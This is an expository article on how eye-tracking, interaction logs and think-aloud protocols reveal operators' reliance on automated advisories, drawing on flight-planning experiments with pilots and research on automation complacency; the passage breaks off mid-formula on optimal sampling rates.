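# Eye-tracking and verbal protocols as evidence of how operators use automated advisories

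## What gaze, logs and speech can show about reliance

Many jobs now involve deciding what to do with a machine's advice. An *advisory* is a recommendation, alert or classification given to a person who decides or can intervene. For example, planning software proposes a diversion to a pilot, an image classifier marks a suspicious patch on a mammogram, or an alarm alerts a plant operator to a failed pump. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies people at work with machines, want to know how people use advisories because both too much and too little reliance cause problems. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so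 lost much of the benefit.

The evidence comes mainly from three sources. An eye-tracker records where the operator looked, an interaction log records what the operator did at the controls, and a verbal protocol is the transcript of what the operator said during the task or after it.

### One wrong advisory, several explanations

Suppose an operator supervises four unmanned aircraft from a single screen. A hazard area appears on the map, and the planning software proposes new routes for all four, one of which runs through the hazard. Three seconds later the operator clicks to accept, and the aircraft on that route is damaged.

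The operator's click to accept the route has several possible explanations. She may never have looked at the map. She may have looked at both the hazard and the route without realizing that they would meet. She may have seen the conflict but deferred to the planner because she thought it had information she lacked. Or she may have had time only to accept because two other aircraft were waiting for her. Each explanation calls for a different remedy: a more conspicuous hazard symbol, better training, a planner that displays its reasons, or fewer aircraft per operator. A designer who assumes the wrong explanation will therefore probably fix the wrong thing.

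A single wrong acceptance does not show that an operator trusts the automation too much. If the planner is right 98 times in 100 and a proper check takes twenty seconds, accepting its advice without checking may be a sensible policy. Lee and See note that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though it will lead to some incorrect outcomes.

### Trust, reliance and miscalibration

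Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust therefore plays no role where the outcome is certain or the person has nothing to lose. *Reliance* is behaviour, either acting on the automation's output or leaving a task to it.

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the automation shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust helps to form an intention to rely on the automation, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances permit. Workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of engaging the automation also affect the intention, and lack of time can prevent the operator from acting on it. Trust is therefore difficult to measure. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*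 as a latent variable that researchers can only infer.

Heavy workload is the usual example of high reliance with low trust. Busy operators may leave a task to the automation because they have no attention to spare for doing it themselves, and Kohn and colleagues consider it highly likely that users sometimes rely on systems they distrust. Conversely, a pilot who enjoys flying by hand may leave the autopilot off while trusting it completely. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* also reports an older proposal that operators have a general bias towards manual control. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* lists knowingly picking the option with the worse expected outcome as one cause of poor choices about automation. The pilot who enjoys manual control is an example of this if the autopilot flies better.

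*Miscalibration* is a mismatch between the operator's trust and what the automation can do in the situation. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. The corresponding behaviours are *over-reliance*, which is accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance*, which is rejecting or ignoring right advice. Parasuraman and Riley use the words misuse and disuse in nearly the same way.

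An operator's trust can be about right on average and still be badly miscalibrated. Suppose the route planner is right 95% of the time in open country, where it gives 70% of its advisories, and 60% of the time near moving hazards, where it gives the rest. Its overall reliability is then 84.5%. An operator who expects it to be right about 85% of the time everywhere is almost exactly right on average, but she overtrusts it near hazards, where errors do damage, and slightly undertrusts it in open country. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks *resolution*, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and *specificity*, which is how far it attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. To claim miscalibration, a researcher therefore needs the automation's reliability in the situation being studied, not just the manufacturer's overall figure.

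### From advisory to action

An operator has to notice an advisory, read it, check it against other information, understand what it implies, judge whether to follow it, and act. Things can go wrong at any of these steps. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, use a similar sequence for airline pilots, from fixation through awareness, understanding and projection (working out what will happen next) to action. They want trainers to identify the step that failed, and they think trainers cannot do this from gaze alone.

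| Link | Records that bear on it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Gaze: first fixation on the advisory after it appears | The operator may catch it by ear or in peripheral vision |
| Read | Gaze: time spent on the advisory's text | Eyes can rest on words while the mind is elsewhere |
| Checked | Gaze on the relevant evidence; log of display requests | The operator may look there for another reason |
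| Understood | Speech; answers to questions about the system | Silence is ambiguous |
| Judged | Speech; ratings of trust | People may supply reasons after the fact |
| Acted on | Log | Letting an advisory take effect may leave no entry |

Gaze and logs cover the two ends of the table fairly well. The evidence on understanding and judgement, in the middle, is weaker because it depends largely on what operators say.

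Mumaw and Billman suggest that appropriate control actions may be the gold standard for evaluation, since a pilot who does the right thing has presumably noticed and understood what called for it. That inference works when the pilot has to come up with the action, but much less well when an advisory supplies it. An operator who accepts a correct route without reading it takes the same action as one who studied the map first. Experimenters therefore mix wrong advisories in with the right ones, because checking is likely to change what an operator does only when the advisory is wrong.

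### From gaze samples to measures

A screen-mounted eye-tracker films the eyes, usually under infrared light, and computes many times a second where on the screen they point. Before the task, the operator calibrates the tracker by looking at a series of known positions so that the software can fit its calculation to her eyes.

Peters, Surana and Bertuccelli (2015), in *Eye-Tracking Metrics for Task-Based Supervisory Control*, ran a pilot study on an interface much like the one in the example. Four men each spent ten minutes supervising four or eight simulated unmanned vehicles, steering them around hazards and searching camera images for targets. The eye tracker recorded 60 samples a second, each with a time stamp, horizontal and vertical positions in pixels, the pupil's diameter, and a code from 0 to 4 for how uncertain the measurement was. One participant's session produced 37,606 samples.

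The eye moves in jumps, called saccades, and stays nearly still between them for a few tenths of a second. Software has to find these still periods, called *fixations*, in the samples. Peters and colleagues counted movement slower than 30 degrees per second as part of a fixation and anything faster as part of a saccade. At 60 samples a second, that threshold amounts to half a degree of movement from one sample to the next, or some 6 millimetres on a screen 70 cm away. A fixation of a quarter of a second takes up about fifteen samples, and the researchers replaced the positions within each fixation with their average.

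The main alternative is a dispersion rule, which ignores speed. The software takes a run of samples covering a minimum time, often around 100 milliseconds, and checks whether they all fall within a small patch, perhaps one degree across. If they do, it extends the run until a sample falls outside the patch, and counts the run as one fixation. The two rules can give different fixation counts for the same recording, so any count depends on the rule and its settings. For example, when an operator's eyes follow a symbol moving across a map at 10 degrees per second, a velocity rule with the 30-degree-per-second threshold produces one long fixation, whereas the dispersion rule produces several short ones.

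Next the researcher draws *areas of interest*, regions of the display to which the software assigns fixations. Peters and colleagues drew six, including the map, camera image, message panel and route re-planning panel, and used a seventh category for fixations anywhere else.

*Dwell time* is the total time that gaze stays within an area, often given as a share of task time. It is the most common summary, but it leaves out when the person looked. A related measure in the pilot study, the share of gaze events, shows how an overall figure can hide large differences. For the participant just mentioned, 16.4% of gaze events were on the map over the whole session, but the share was 4.2% while he was searching a camera image and 50.9% the rest of the time. An overall figure also can't show whether the operator who accepted the bad route looked at the map in the three seconds before she clicked.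 Mumaw and Billman recommend tying fixations to events to answer such questions.

A *visit* is an unbroken stay in one area, from the moment gaze enters to the moment it leaves, however many fixations it contains. A *transition* is a move between areas. Researchers often collect transitions in a matrix whose entries are probabilities:

p(i→j) = number of moves from area i to area j ÷ number of all moves out of area i

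If 40 fixations on the advisory each had a successor, and 10 of the successors fell on the map, the matrix entry for advisory to map is 0.25. Peters and colleagues used this form of the matrix, in which a next fixation in the same area also counts as a move. They had to assume that the next fixation depends only on the present one. This loses information that matters here, because a proper check often goes from the advisory to the map and back, and a one-step matrix cannot preserve a sequence of three.

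*Time since last look*, which Mumaw and Billman call neglect latency, is how long ago the operator last looked at an area. It supports one of the stronger inferences from gaze. If a hazard appeared on the map eight seconds ago and the operator last fixated the map twenty seconds ago, she has not looked directly at the hazard. She may have noticed a change in peripheral vision, but Mumaw and Billman think awareness is unlikely without a fixation.

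Inferring awareness from gaze is less reliable. A pilot can look at an instrument while thinking about a holiday or interpreting a radio call. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, which Mumaw and Billman cite, almost half of the viewers following one part of the action in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. People who notice an indication may still not know what it means, as has happened with pilots and autopilot modes.

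### How far off a tracker can be

All of this supposes that the tracker puts the gaze in the right place. Tracker error is an angle, so its size on the screen grows with viewing distance:

error on screen = viewing distance × tan(error angle)

At a viewing distance of 70 cm, a gaze error of 1 degree is about 1.2 cm on the screen (70 × 0.0175). At 96 pixels per inch, that is roughly 46 pixels, or two to three lines of ordinary text.

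Suppose the four proposed routes are listed in a table with rows 1 cm high, and the operator looks at the middle of the second row. The edge of the row is half a centimetre away, so a downward error of 1.2 cm puts her recorded gaze in the third row. The data will show that she ignored the bad route and read the one below it. Rows would have to be at least 2.4 cm high for a look at the centre to be recorded in the correct row despite an error of that size in either direction, and higher still for looks near the edge.

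Averaging gaze samples reduces random scatter but does not remove a constant offset, which shifts every sample the same way. Offsets are hard to notice because the data still look clean. Researchers usually guard against them by spacing the important fields widely, leaving unassigned gaps between areas of interest, and having the operator look at known points again at the end of the session to see how far the calibration has drifted. If the fields are too close together for these measures to work, researchers should merge them and report only that the operator looked at the table.

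Trackers also lose data. Two of the four participants in the study by Peters and colleagues squinted and leaned towards the screen because the text was too small, and neither yielded a complete gaze record. Even in one of the complete records, the tracker coded only about 86% of the man's 37,088 samples as accurate. The other 14% amounts to nearly a minute and a half of a ten-minute mission. If the operator in the example had glanced at the map during such a gap, an analyst would find no fixation there and might conclude that she never checked. Analysts therefore need to confirm that the tracker was working at that moment before they treat a missing look as evidence.

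### What an interaction log contains

An interaction log is a time-stamped record of advisories, display requests and control actions. In the example, it might show that the route proposal appeared at 14:02:10.0 and that the operator accepted it with a click at 14:02:13.1 without opening another display. Logs are cheap to collect, cover every operator in full and interrupt nobody. They also provide context for gaze data. The pilot study used its log to separate searching from not searching, counting each search from the click that opened an image to the click that marked the target.

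The eye-tracking record and the interface log need a common clock before they can be combined. If their clocks differ by 300 milliseconds, a short look at the map just before a click can appear to come just after it, making it seem that the operator did not check the map before clicking.

A log omits whatever the operator does without touching the controls, including reading, listening, thinking and deciding not to act. *Verification*, consulting the information needed to tell whether an advisory is correct, appears in the log only if it takes an action. If the map always shows the hazards, the operator can check an advisory just by looking, and the log won't record it. Hiding the hazards behind a button means each check is logged, but people may check less often because of the extra step. Some experimenters deliberately make checking more burdensome. Kohn and colleagues mention a study in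 which every check carried a thirty-second penalty.

The same delay can count for or against trust, depending on what it measures. By the conventions that Kohn and colleagues describe, a short delay before following a recommendation suggests trust, because a doubtful person would stop to consider it. A long delay before responding to an event that falls within the automation's task also suggests trust, because a person who relied on the automation would be unprepared to step in, though they add that the evidence for this second convention is mixed. Researchers should therefore decide how to interpret a delay before they see the data.

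Agreement rates can overstate reliance, because an operator who accepts a route may have been about to choose it anyway. Some researchers therefore ask people for their own answer first, and count only the cases where the advisory differs and the person switches to it. It also helps to measure acceptance of right and wrong advisories separately. Suppose 90 of 100 advisories are right and an operator accepts all 100. Her decisions are 90% correct, but she has accepted all ten wrong advisories. An operator who rejects five of the wrong ones and five of the right ones is also 90% correct, so overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two.

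### How speech becomes data

In *concurrent think-aloud*, the operator says what she is thinking while she works, which may change the task. In *retrospective think-aloud*, she reports it afterwards, often while watching a replay of the screen, sometimes with her own gaze drawn on it. This relies on memory, and Mumaw and Billman warn that certain kinds of awareness are then less likely to come up. They prefer speech that the work already calls for, such as a pilot calling out a mode or telling a colleague that the aircraft is too high. When the work doesn't call for speech, an evaluator can ask operators to describe what they are aware of and why they are acting.

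The researcher records the speech with time stamps, transcribes it, and divides it into segments, usually one idea or one clause each. The operator in the example might say "it wants number three to go north, that's quicker, fine", which has three segments in which she reads the advisory, evaluates it, and accepts it. The researcher then gives each segment a code from a written scheme with definitions and examples, such as "states the advisory", "compares with other information", "gives a reason" or "expresses doubt". She gives speed as a reason and never mentions the hazard. That is some evidence that she did not consider the hazard, though not strong evidence, because people don't say everything they think and tend to say least when they are busiest.

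Coding takes judgement, so at least two people should code the same segments independently, preferably without knowing which advisories were wrong. Raw agreement between them is a poor guide, since two coders who use one code for nearly everything will agree often by luck. The common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

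A coding scheme can have a good overall kappa even if coders agree little more than chance would predict on doubt about the advisory, which is often the rarest code in the transcript and the one that matters most for judging trust. Suppose two coders each mark 6 of 100 segments as expressing doubt, but only 2 of those segments are the same. They agree on those 2 and on the 90 that neither marked, so observed agreement is 92%. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or about 88.7%, of the segments, so kappa is 0.29, which is poor. Researchers do better to report agreement separately for each code, calculated before the coders meet to settle their differences.

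## Airline pilots thinking aloud about computer-suggested routes

In the early 1990s, a research team at Ohio State University asked 30 airline pilots to think aloud while they planned routes around storms. All the pilots used the same planning program, but some had to work out new routes themselves while others started with a route the computer had suggested. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) is about how a suggestion changes the data pilots examine, the alternatives they consider and the way they judge them. The computer logged every action with its time, and a video camera recorded what the pilots said and did. The team did not use an eye-tracker, so "looked at" the winds in their account means that a pilot opened the wind display.

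### Three versions of a planning program

Airliners rarely fly exactly the route planned before take-off. When storms move, runways close or passengers fall ill, the crew, the airline's dispatchers on the ground and air traffic control have to amend the plan. The program in the experiment, the Flight-Planning Test Bed, supported this work on two screens. One showed a map of the United States on which the pilot could display the network of waypoints and airways, along with storms and winds, either current or forecast for one hour ahead. The other gave the altitude and expected turbulence for each leg of a route, and compared up to four routes by arrival time, distance and remaining fuel.

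Ten pilots could only sketch routes. They clicked on one waypoint after another, and the computer filled in the fuel, times and recommended altitudes. Ten others could also set the worst turbulence and precipitation they would accept and have the computer find the shortest route within those limits. The last ten had both tools, but each case opened with a suggested route already on the map, which the computer had chosen to avoid all forecast turbulence and precipitation.

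The pilots were all men, came from eight airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each was randomly assigned to one version. After about 90 minutes of training, they all worked through the same four cases in the same order. Smith and McCoy (1991), in *Enroute Flight Planning*, a progress report on the experiment, add that the team wrote its coding categories before collecting data, based on predictions about how pilots would behave with each version. This is good practice because researchers who write their categories after reading the transcripts can easily tailor them to the result they hope for.

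An experimenter read each case aloud. For the automatic group he added that the computer had suggested the orange route, and that the pilot could accept it, keep the original plan or develop his own. These pilots both heard about the advisory and saw it, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### The case in which the computer was wrong

In the third case, the pilot was two minutes into a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Thunderstorms were scattered over a large area, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000 feet. The computer proposed an eastern route if the pilot allowed no turbulence or precipitation, and a western route if he allowed light turbulence and light precipitation. The automatic group saw the eastern route first.

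The eastern route was poor because it ran between two severe storm cells and very close to the forecast position of an intense one. Summer storms in Texas are notoriously volatile, and the two cells could have grown and joined. The computer's search ignored this risk because it treated the forecast as certain, so it counted any forecast gap between the storms as safe. Layton and his co-authors call this kind of weakness *brittleness*, meaning that software works in the situations its designers anticipated and fails in others. They chose the case to see whether pilots would use their own knowledge of forecasts to reject the advice.

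One of the ten sketching-only pilots chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten who could request routes and four of the ten who received one automatically. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". That is a strong claim to base on four pilots compared with one. Neither account gives a significance test for this split. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.30, meaning that if the design made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about three in ten experiments.

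The middle figure, three out of ten, is even less reliable. When Smith and McCoy wrote their progress report, nine pilots had used the version with routes on request, and none had chosen the eastern route. One more pilot could add at most one to that count, so the team probably reclassified at least two of the earlier choices, though it did not report this in the 1994 paper.

The order of the cases also matters. Before the third case, the automatic group had seen two suggestions from the computer, both sound. In the second case, its northern route saved eight minutes and about 3% of the fuel compared with the southern routes that four sketching-only pilots chose. Some of the four who accepted the eastern route in the third case may have reasonably concluded from this experience that the computer's routes were good. Because every pilot met the cases in the same order, the counts can't show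 how much of the effect came from that experience.

### What the suggestion changed

Pilots who are given a suggested route might stop looking for alternatives. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group worked out more than one kind of route in detail, such as one north of the storm and one south of it.

| Case | Sketching only | Routes on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
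| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

The first case supports the idea that pilots accept poor routes because they explore less (p < 0.01), but the third contradicts it. In the third case, the automatic group explored the most (p < 0.022) and still accepted the poor route most often. The counting method may explain part of the difference. If the suggested route counted as one kind, a pilot in the automatic group had to work out only one more to reach two, while a sketching-only pilot had to work out both. Even so, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group considered something other than the computer's suggestion. All thirty pilots also displayed the storm radar in that case, so a record of which displays they opened would not have distinguished those who accepted the poor route from those who rejected it.

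The protocols suggest that the groups differed in what they thought about while looking at the same data. This was clearest in the first case, a flight from Portland to the Chicago area with a line of storms across its path. All thirty pilots went north of the storms. In each group that could get routes from the computer, nine of the ten pilots took its northern route, which turned towards the destination fairly early and passed close to the storms. Two of the sketching-only pilots took that route, and six chose a more cautious one further north (p < 0.004 between groups).

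A pilot sketching a northern route had to decide at one waypoint whether to turn towards the destination or carry on past the storm. When he zoomed in to see which airways led out of the waypoint, he could also see how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm. Sketching-only pilots who went further north began to wonder aloud whether the forecast was right. One considered what would happen "if the system moved further north and the thunderstorms started to pop up".

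Eighteen of the twenty pilots with computer-generated routes judged the route on the national map without examining that choice closely. Half of the automatic group never displayed the airways. Pilot C4, who had requested a route, checked the arrival time and fuel, remarked that the route gave him "a shorter flight plan and plenty of fuel at arrival", and accepted it. Nothing he said suggested that he had considered that the forecast might be wrong.

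Both northern routes were reasonable, so C4's brief check did no harm. Layton and colleagues think the same shallow evaluation did harm in the third case, where pilots with computer suggestions again seemed to reason little about forecast uncertainty. They admit they had not expected the effect in the first case. They had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions might make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they worked out the waypoint's role only after seeing what the pilots did. Their explanation fits the logs and the speech well, but a new experiment would have to test it.

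### Two pilots who chose the same bad route

Pilot A9 was in the automatic group. In the third case, he compared the suggested eastern route with the original plan on arrival figures and turbulence before looking at any weather. Then he compared the two routes against the storms. He sketched his own western alternative via Amarillo and Roswell and checked its turbulence. The forecast gave moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he dropped the western route and took the computer's eastern one. In the debriefing, he said he would actually prefer the western route.

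A9's verbal protocol shows that he rejected the western route because of turbulence alone, without weighing it against the danger of flying between two storms, and then took the eastern route by default. Several others in the automatic group followed the same steps. The log alone would suggest that A9 had verified the advice carefully, because it would show that he opened the weather displays, built an alternative and checked it before accepting the advice.

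Turbulence had led A9 to give up on a route, but C8, a pilot who could request routes, planned around it. He asked for a route with no turbulence or precipitation and got the same eastern suggestion. After examining the weather, he sketched a western route, found moderate turbulence there too, and raised the altitude of the affected leg to avoid it. He then tried a variation, spent a long time studying how the storms were moving, and chose his first western route, accepting that he might have to change it later.

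Pilot S6 received no computer suggestion but also chose the eastern route. He built his plan one waypoint at a time. From Pueblo, he chose Amarillo over Tucumcari because it was further from a storm. From Amarillo, he chose Wichita Falls, which put him on the eastern side, between the two severe cells. He never compared the eastern route as a whole with a western one. Layton and colleagues liken this to *elimination by aspects*, the psychologist Amos Tversky's term for discarding options on one criterion at a time.

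S6 was also looking at the wrong weather map. The forecast map showed storms just south of Pueblo, which probably discouraged him from going west. The current map, which was the relevant one for that early part of the flight, showed no storms there. Several pilots seemed not to realize which of the two maps they had open.

A9 and S6 took the same final action for different reasons, so they needed different remedies. A more prominent label for current and forecast weather might have helped S6, but probably not A9, who needed a prompt to compare the two routes on everything that mattered. Layton and colleagues propose that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to examine the weather to choose between them. They warn, however, that pilots might then fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one.

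Pilot C3 shows that a good choice is just as ambiguous. He also requested a route in the third case, but allowed light turbulence and precipitation, so the computer gave him the western route. He compared it with the original plan, saw that it added little time, and accepted it after examining the weather only briefly. If he had set stricter limits and checked as little, he might well have accepted the eastern route.

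Layton and colleagues reject "overreliance" as an explanation, calling it too shallow to guide design. They are right that the word explains little. It accurately describes A9, who accepted wrong advice, but it omits that he had explored an alternative and had a reason for rejecting it. Researchers are still working on the problem of pilots who start from the computer's answer. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares aids that recommend a decision, which push pilots to reason backwards from it, with aids that give no recommendation but help pilots evaluate their surroundings throughout the flight.

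### The repetition with dispatchers

The team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who prepare flight plans and help crews change them. Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) report in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* that only the participants differed. The team had planned to use 30 dispatchers, ten on each version, so the groups were at least as small as the pilots'.

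Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) bring the two experiments together in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* and conclude that a suggestion made early in a person's evaluation of a problem can significantly affect how they assess the situation and judge the alternatives. Including dispatchers makes it less likely that the effect depends on a habit peculiar to pilots, and roughly doubles the number of participants. But the dispatchers used the same program on the same four cases, including the same bad route through Texas, so the second experiment provides little evidence about how people respond to other kinds of bad advice.

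### Voicing, recoding and explaining

All of this depends on whether what the pilots said fairly reflects what they thought. The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the best-known defence of the method in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) and later in the book *Protocol Analysis*. In their model, people can report the information they are attending to, which they hold in short-term memory, but not the processes that brought it there. A pilot who recognizes a dangerous cloud formation at a glance can say that it looks dangerous but cannot describe how he recognized it.

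Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of speech. At the first, a person voices thoughts that are already in words, such as a waypoint's name he is repeating to himself while he looks for it on the map. At the second, he puts into words a thought that was not verbal, as when he sees the storm drifting towards his route and describes it. This takes time but should not change the course of his thinking. At the third, he explains himself, perhaps by saying why he prefers the western route. To do that he may have to look for reasons and make comparisons he would not otherwise have made, which can change his decision.

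A change in performance caused by speaking is called *reactivity*. According to Fox and Charness's (2010) summary of the model, reactivity is more likely when participants are told to say more than the words that naturally accompany their thinking. Ericsson and Simon therefore recommend telling participants simply to think aloud, and discouraging descriptions and explanations.

In practice the levels are hard to tell apart. One pilot in the experiment weighed fuel against the passengers' comfort and concluded, "Better to use a little fuel for that." He may have been deciding as he spoke, or justifying to the experimenter a decision he had already made, and the transcript would look the same either way. The timing in the log sometimes helps, because a reason that a pilot gives after selecting a route is more likely to be a justification than one he gives while still comparing routes.

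### Does thinking aloud change performance?

Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested the model in 2011 with a meta-analysis of 94 studies and nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it in silence. For plain thinking aloud, the correlation between speaking and performance was −0.03, which they could not distinguish from zero. If about half of all people succeed at a task, that correlation means roughly 48.5% of those who think aloud succeed, compared with 51.5% of those who work in silence. People told to describe or explain their thinking performed better than the silent groups. All the kinds of speaking tended to slow people down.

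This is good evidence that thinking aloud does not generally make people better or worse at a task, but weaker evidence that a particular protocol reflects undisturbed thinking. The average effect can be near zero even when speaking helps on some tasks and hurts on others. In 1993 Jonathan Schooler, Stellan Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks reported that thinking aloud made people worse at insight problems, which people tend to solve by suddenly seeing the problem differently. Performance is also a coarse measure, because two pilots can examine quite different data and still choose equally good routes.

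The flight-planning experiment had no silent group, so it can't show whether speaking changed the pilots' choices. But all three groups thought aloud, so an effect that was the same for everyone could not have produced the differences between them. Speaking may still have affected the groups unequally. Sketching a route leg by leg gives pilots more to talk about than accepting a finished one, and putting each choice into words might itself have led them to question the forecast.

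The slowness of thinking aloud matters more in supervisory tasks that require quick responses. The pilots in the experiment could take several minutes over a case, but an operator with three seconds to respond to an advisory may have to stop talking or delay the response. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013) point out that thinking aloud may also tie a person's attention more closely to the current task, making them less receptive to a signal from elsewhere or slower to switch to it. Experimenters who use think-aloud to study alarms should therefore include a silent group, or at least some silent trials, and compare response times.

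### Nisbett and Wilson's objection

A verbal protocol can contain false reasons even when producing it doesn't affect performance. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable. In one of their studies, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have played a part when the researchers asked.

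Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the causes of their own behaviour and, when asked about them, offer a plausible theory instead. Part of their evidence was that outsiders, told about the situation and asked to guess, tended to name the same causes as the participants. If the participants could observe the real causes, their answers should have been more accurate than the outsiders' guesses.

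Ericsson and Simon replied that most of these studies had asked people afterwards to explain their behaviour, often by asking about an influence they had never attended to. Their own claim covers only what a person is attending to at the time. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know much about the contents of their own minds, such as what they are currently attending to, but doubted that people have access to the processes behind their judgements. The two positions are therefore closer than the papers' titles suggest. On both views, a pilot can report that he is reading a turbulence forecast, but there is reason to doubt him if he says that the computer's suggestion did not influence his choice.

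The flight-planning experiment is fairly well protected against this objection because the researchers assigned the versions at random and compared the groups, rather than asking pilots whether the suggestion had influenced them. A9's remarks and actions are evidence that he checked the turbulence and had a western route in mind, but evidence that an early suggestion affects choices has to come from the comparison between groups. In the third case that comparison is statistically weak, and quotations from the protocols cannot make up for it.

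### Bainbridge on operators' reports

Lisanne Bainbridge had analysed the protocols of operators who thought aloud while dividing a limited supply of electricity among steel furnaces. In *Verbal Reports as Evidence of the Process Operator's Knowledge* (1979), she accepted that such reports can be incomplete and distorted, since operators think faster than they speak and some of their skill is not verbal. She still thought the reports worth collecting, because researchers may have no other practical way to learn what an operator knows about a plant.

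Bainbridge also stressed that different ways of asking bring out different knowledge. An interview tends to produce a general account of how the plant works and what operators should do, while a protocol recorded during the task shows which parts of that knowledge the operator uses, and when.

The pilots' debriefings illustrate her point. According to Smith and McCoy, the four automatic-group pilots who chose the eastern route all judged it a very poor choice once the experimenter had asked them to evaluate the full range of routes. They knew enough about storms to reject it, but during the task they had not used that knowledge or had not given it enough weight. Researchers relying only on the debriefings would have concluded that these pilots could recognize bad advice, while researchers relying only on the pilots' choices might have concluded that they needed more training in weather.

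### What silence shows

The claim that pilots who were given suggested routes reasoned less about uncertainty rests largely on what they did not say. A pilot who never mentions the forecast's reliability may not have thought about it, or he may have considered it too quickly to put into words, been busy with the controls, or thought it too obvious to mention to an experimenter who knew the case.

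How much silence shows depends on how often people voice the thought when they do have it. Suppose that half of all pilots consider the forecast's uncertainty, and that 70% of those who consider it say so. Among the pilots who say nothing about it, the share who considered it anyway is:

(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 23%

If the task is so demanding that only 30% of them voice the thought, the share rises to about 41%, and a pilot's silence is very weak evidence of whether that pilot had the thought.

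A pilot's silence on one topic is more informative when he keeps talking about others. C4 talked about time and fuel while he judged his route, so he was not too busy to speak, and the forecast's reliability would have been a natural thing to mention. If he had said nothing for those twenty seconds, the gap would show almost nothing about what he considered. Experimenters usually respond to such gaps by saying "keep talking", which doesn't suggest a topic.

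It also helps if other people voice the thought in the same case. Sketching-only pilots talked about the storm moving, which shows that pilots could put the topic into words while they planned. But Layton and colleagues do not report how many pilots in each group mentioned uncertainty, or how well independent coders agreed on which remarks counted. Without those figures, a reader cannot tell whether the difference was large or whether the quoted pilots were unusually talkative.

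### Why not ask about trust during the task?

If an experimenter interested in trust asks a pilot "Do you trust it?" while he studies the suggested route, the question may prompt an evaluation he was not already making. To answer, he has to think about how the computer found the route and what it might have missed, such as the chance that the forecast is wrong. He may then check the storms again and reject a route he was about to accept, and the experimenter would record caution that the question had caused. In the meta-analysis, people performed better when they had to explain themselves, so an aid tested this way could look safer than it would be in ordinary use.

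A question about trust also tells the pilot what the study is about. He may then comment on the computer's reliability because he thinks the experimenter wants to hear about it, and those comments no longer show what he would have attended to on his own. If he answers "yes", he may be giving a theory about himself of the kind that Nisbett and Wilson described. It is safer to ask about trust after the last case and to keep the answers separate from the protocol. A pilot who rates his trust in the computer between cases may start the next one by looking for the computer's mistakes.

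## Process-control operators and the checks recorded in their logs

In a control room, automation runs the process and the operator steps in when it fails. Investigators often call an operator who misses a failure *complacent*. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) find in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that definitions of complacency vary but generally have three parts: a person monitors an automated system, looks at it less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. The second part causes most of the problems, because researchers have often inferred from poor performance that the person looked too rarely.

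*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, gave the first experimental evidence that automation can make operators complacent. Forty people steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automated routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were catching far fewer of the routine's failures than the others were. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very efficiently whatever the reliability. The researchers concluded that constant reliability had made the busy participants complacent.

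Parasuraman and Manzey's later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), supports this pattern. It concludes that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention, that both experts and novices show it, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that an operator who misses failures is not necessarily negligent. An operator with several things to watch can look at only one at a time, so she would miss some failures even if she divided her attention perfectly. Suppose a warning stays on the screen for four seconds, and the best possible schedule lets her check for it once every ten seconds. She would catch only 40% of the warnings even if she followed that schedule exactly.

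Moray and Inagaki argue that a miss does not show complacency unless the operator also sampled the automation less often than an optimal observer would have. They call optimal sampling *eutactic*, and describe operators who sample less than that as complacent and those who sample more as sceptical.

### How often should an operator look?

The engineering psychologist John Senders had proposed an optimal rate in the 1960s. He borrowed it from the sampling theorem in communications engineering, which gives the number of evenly spaced samples needed to reconstruct a fluctuating signal:

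looks per second = 2 × bandwidth

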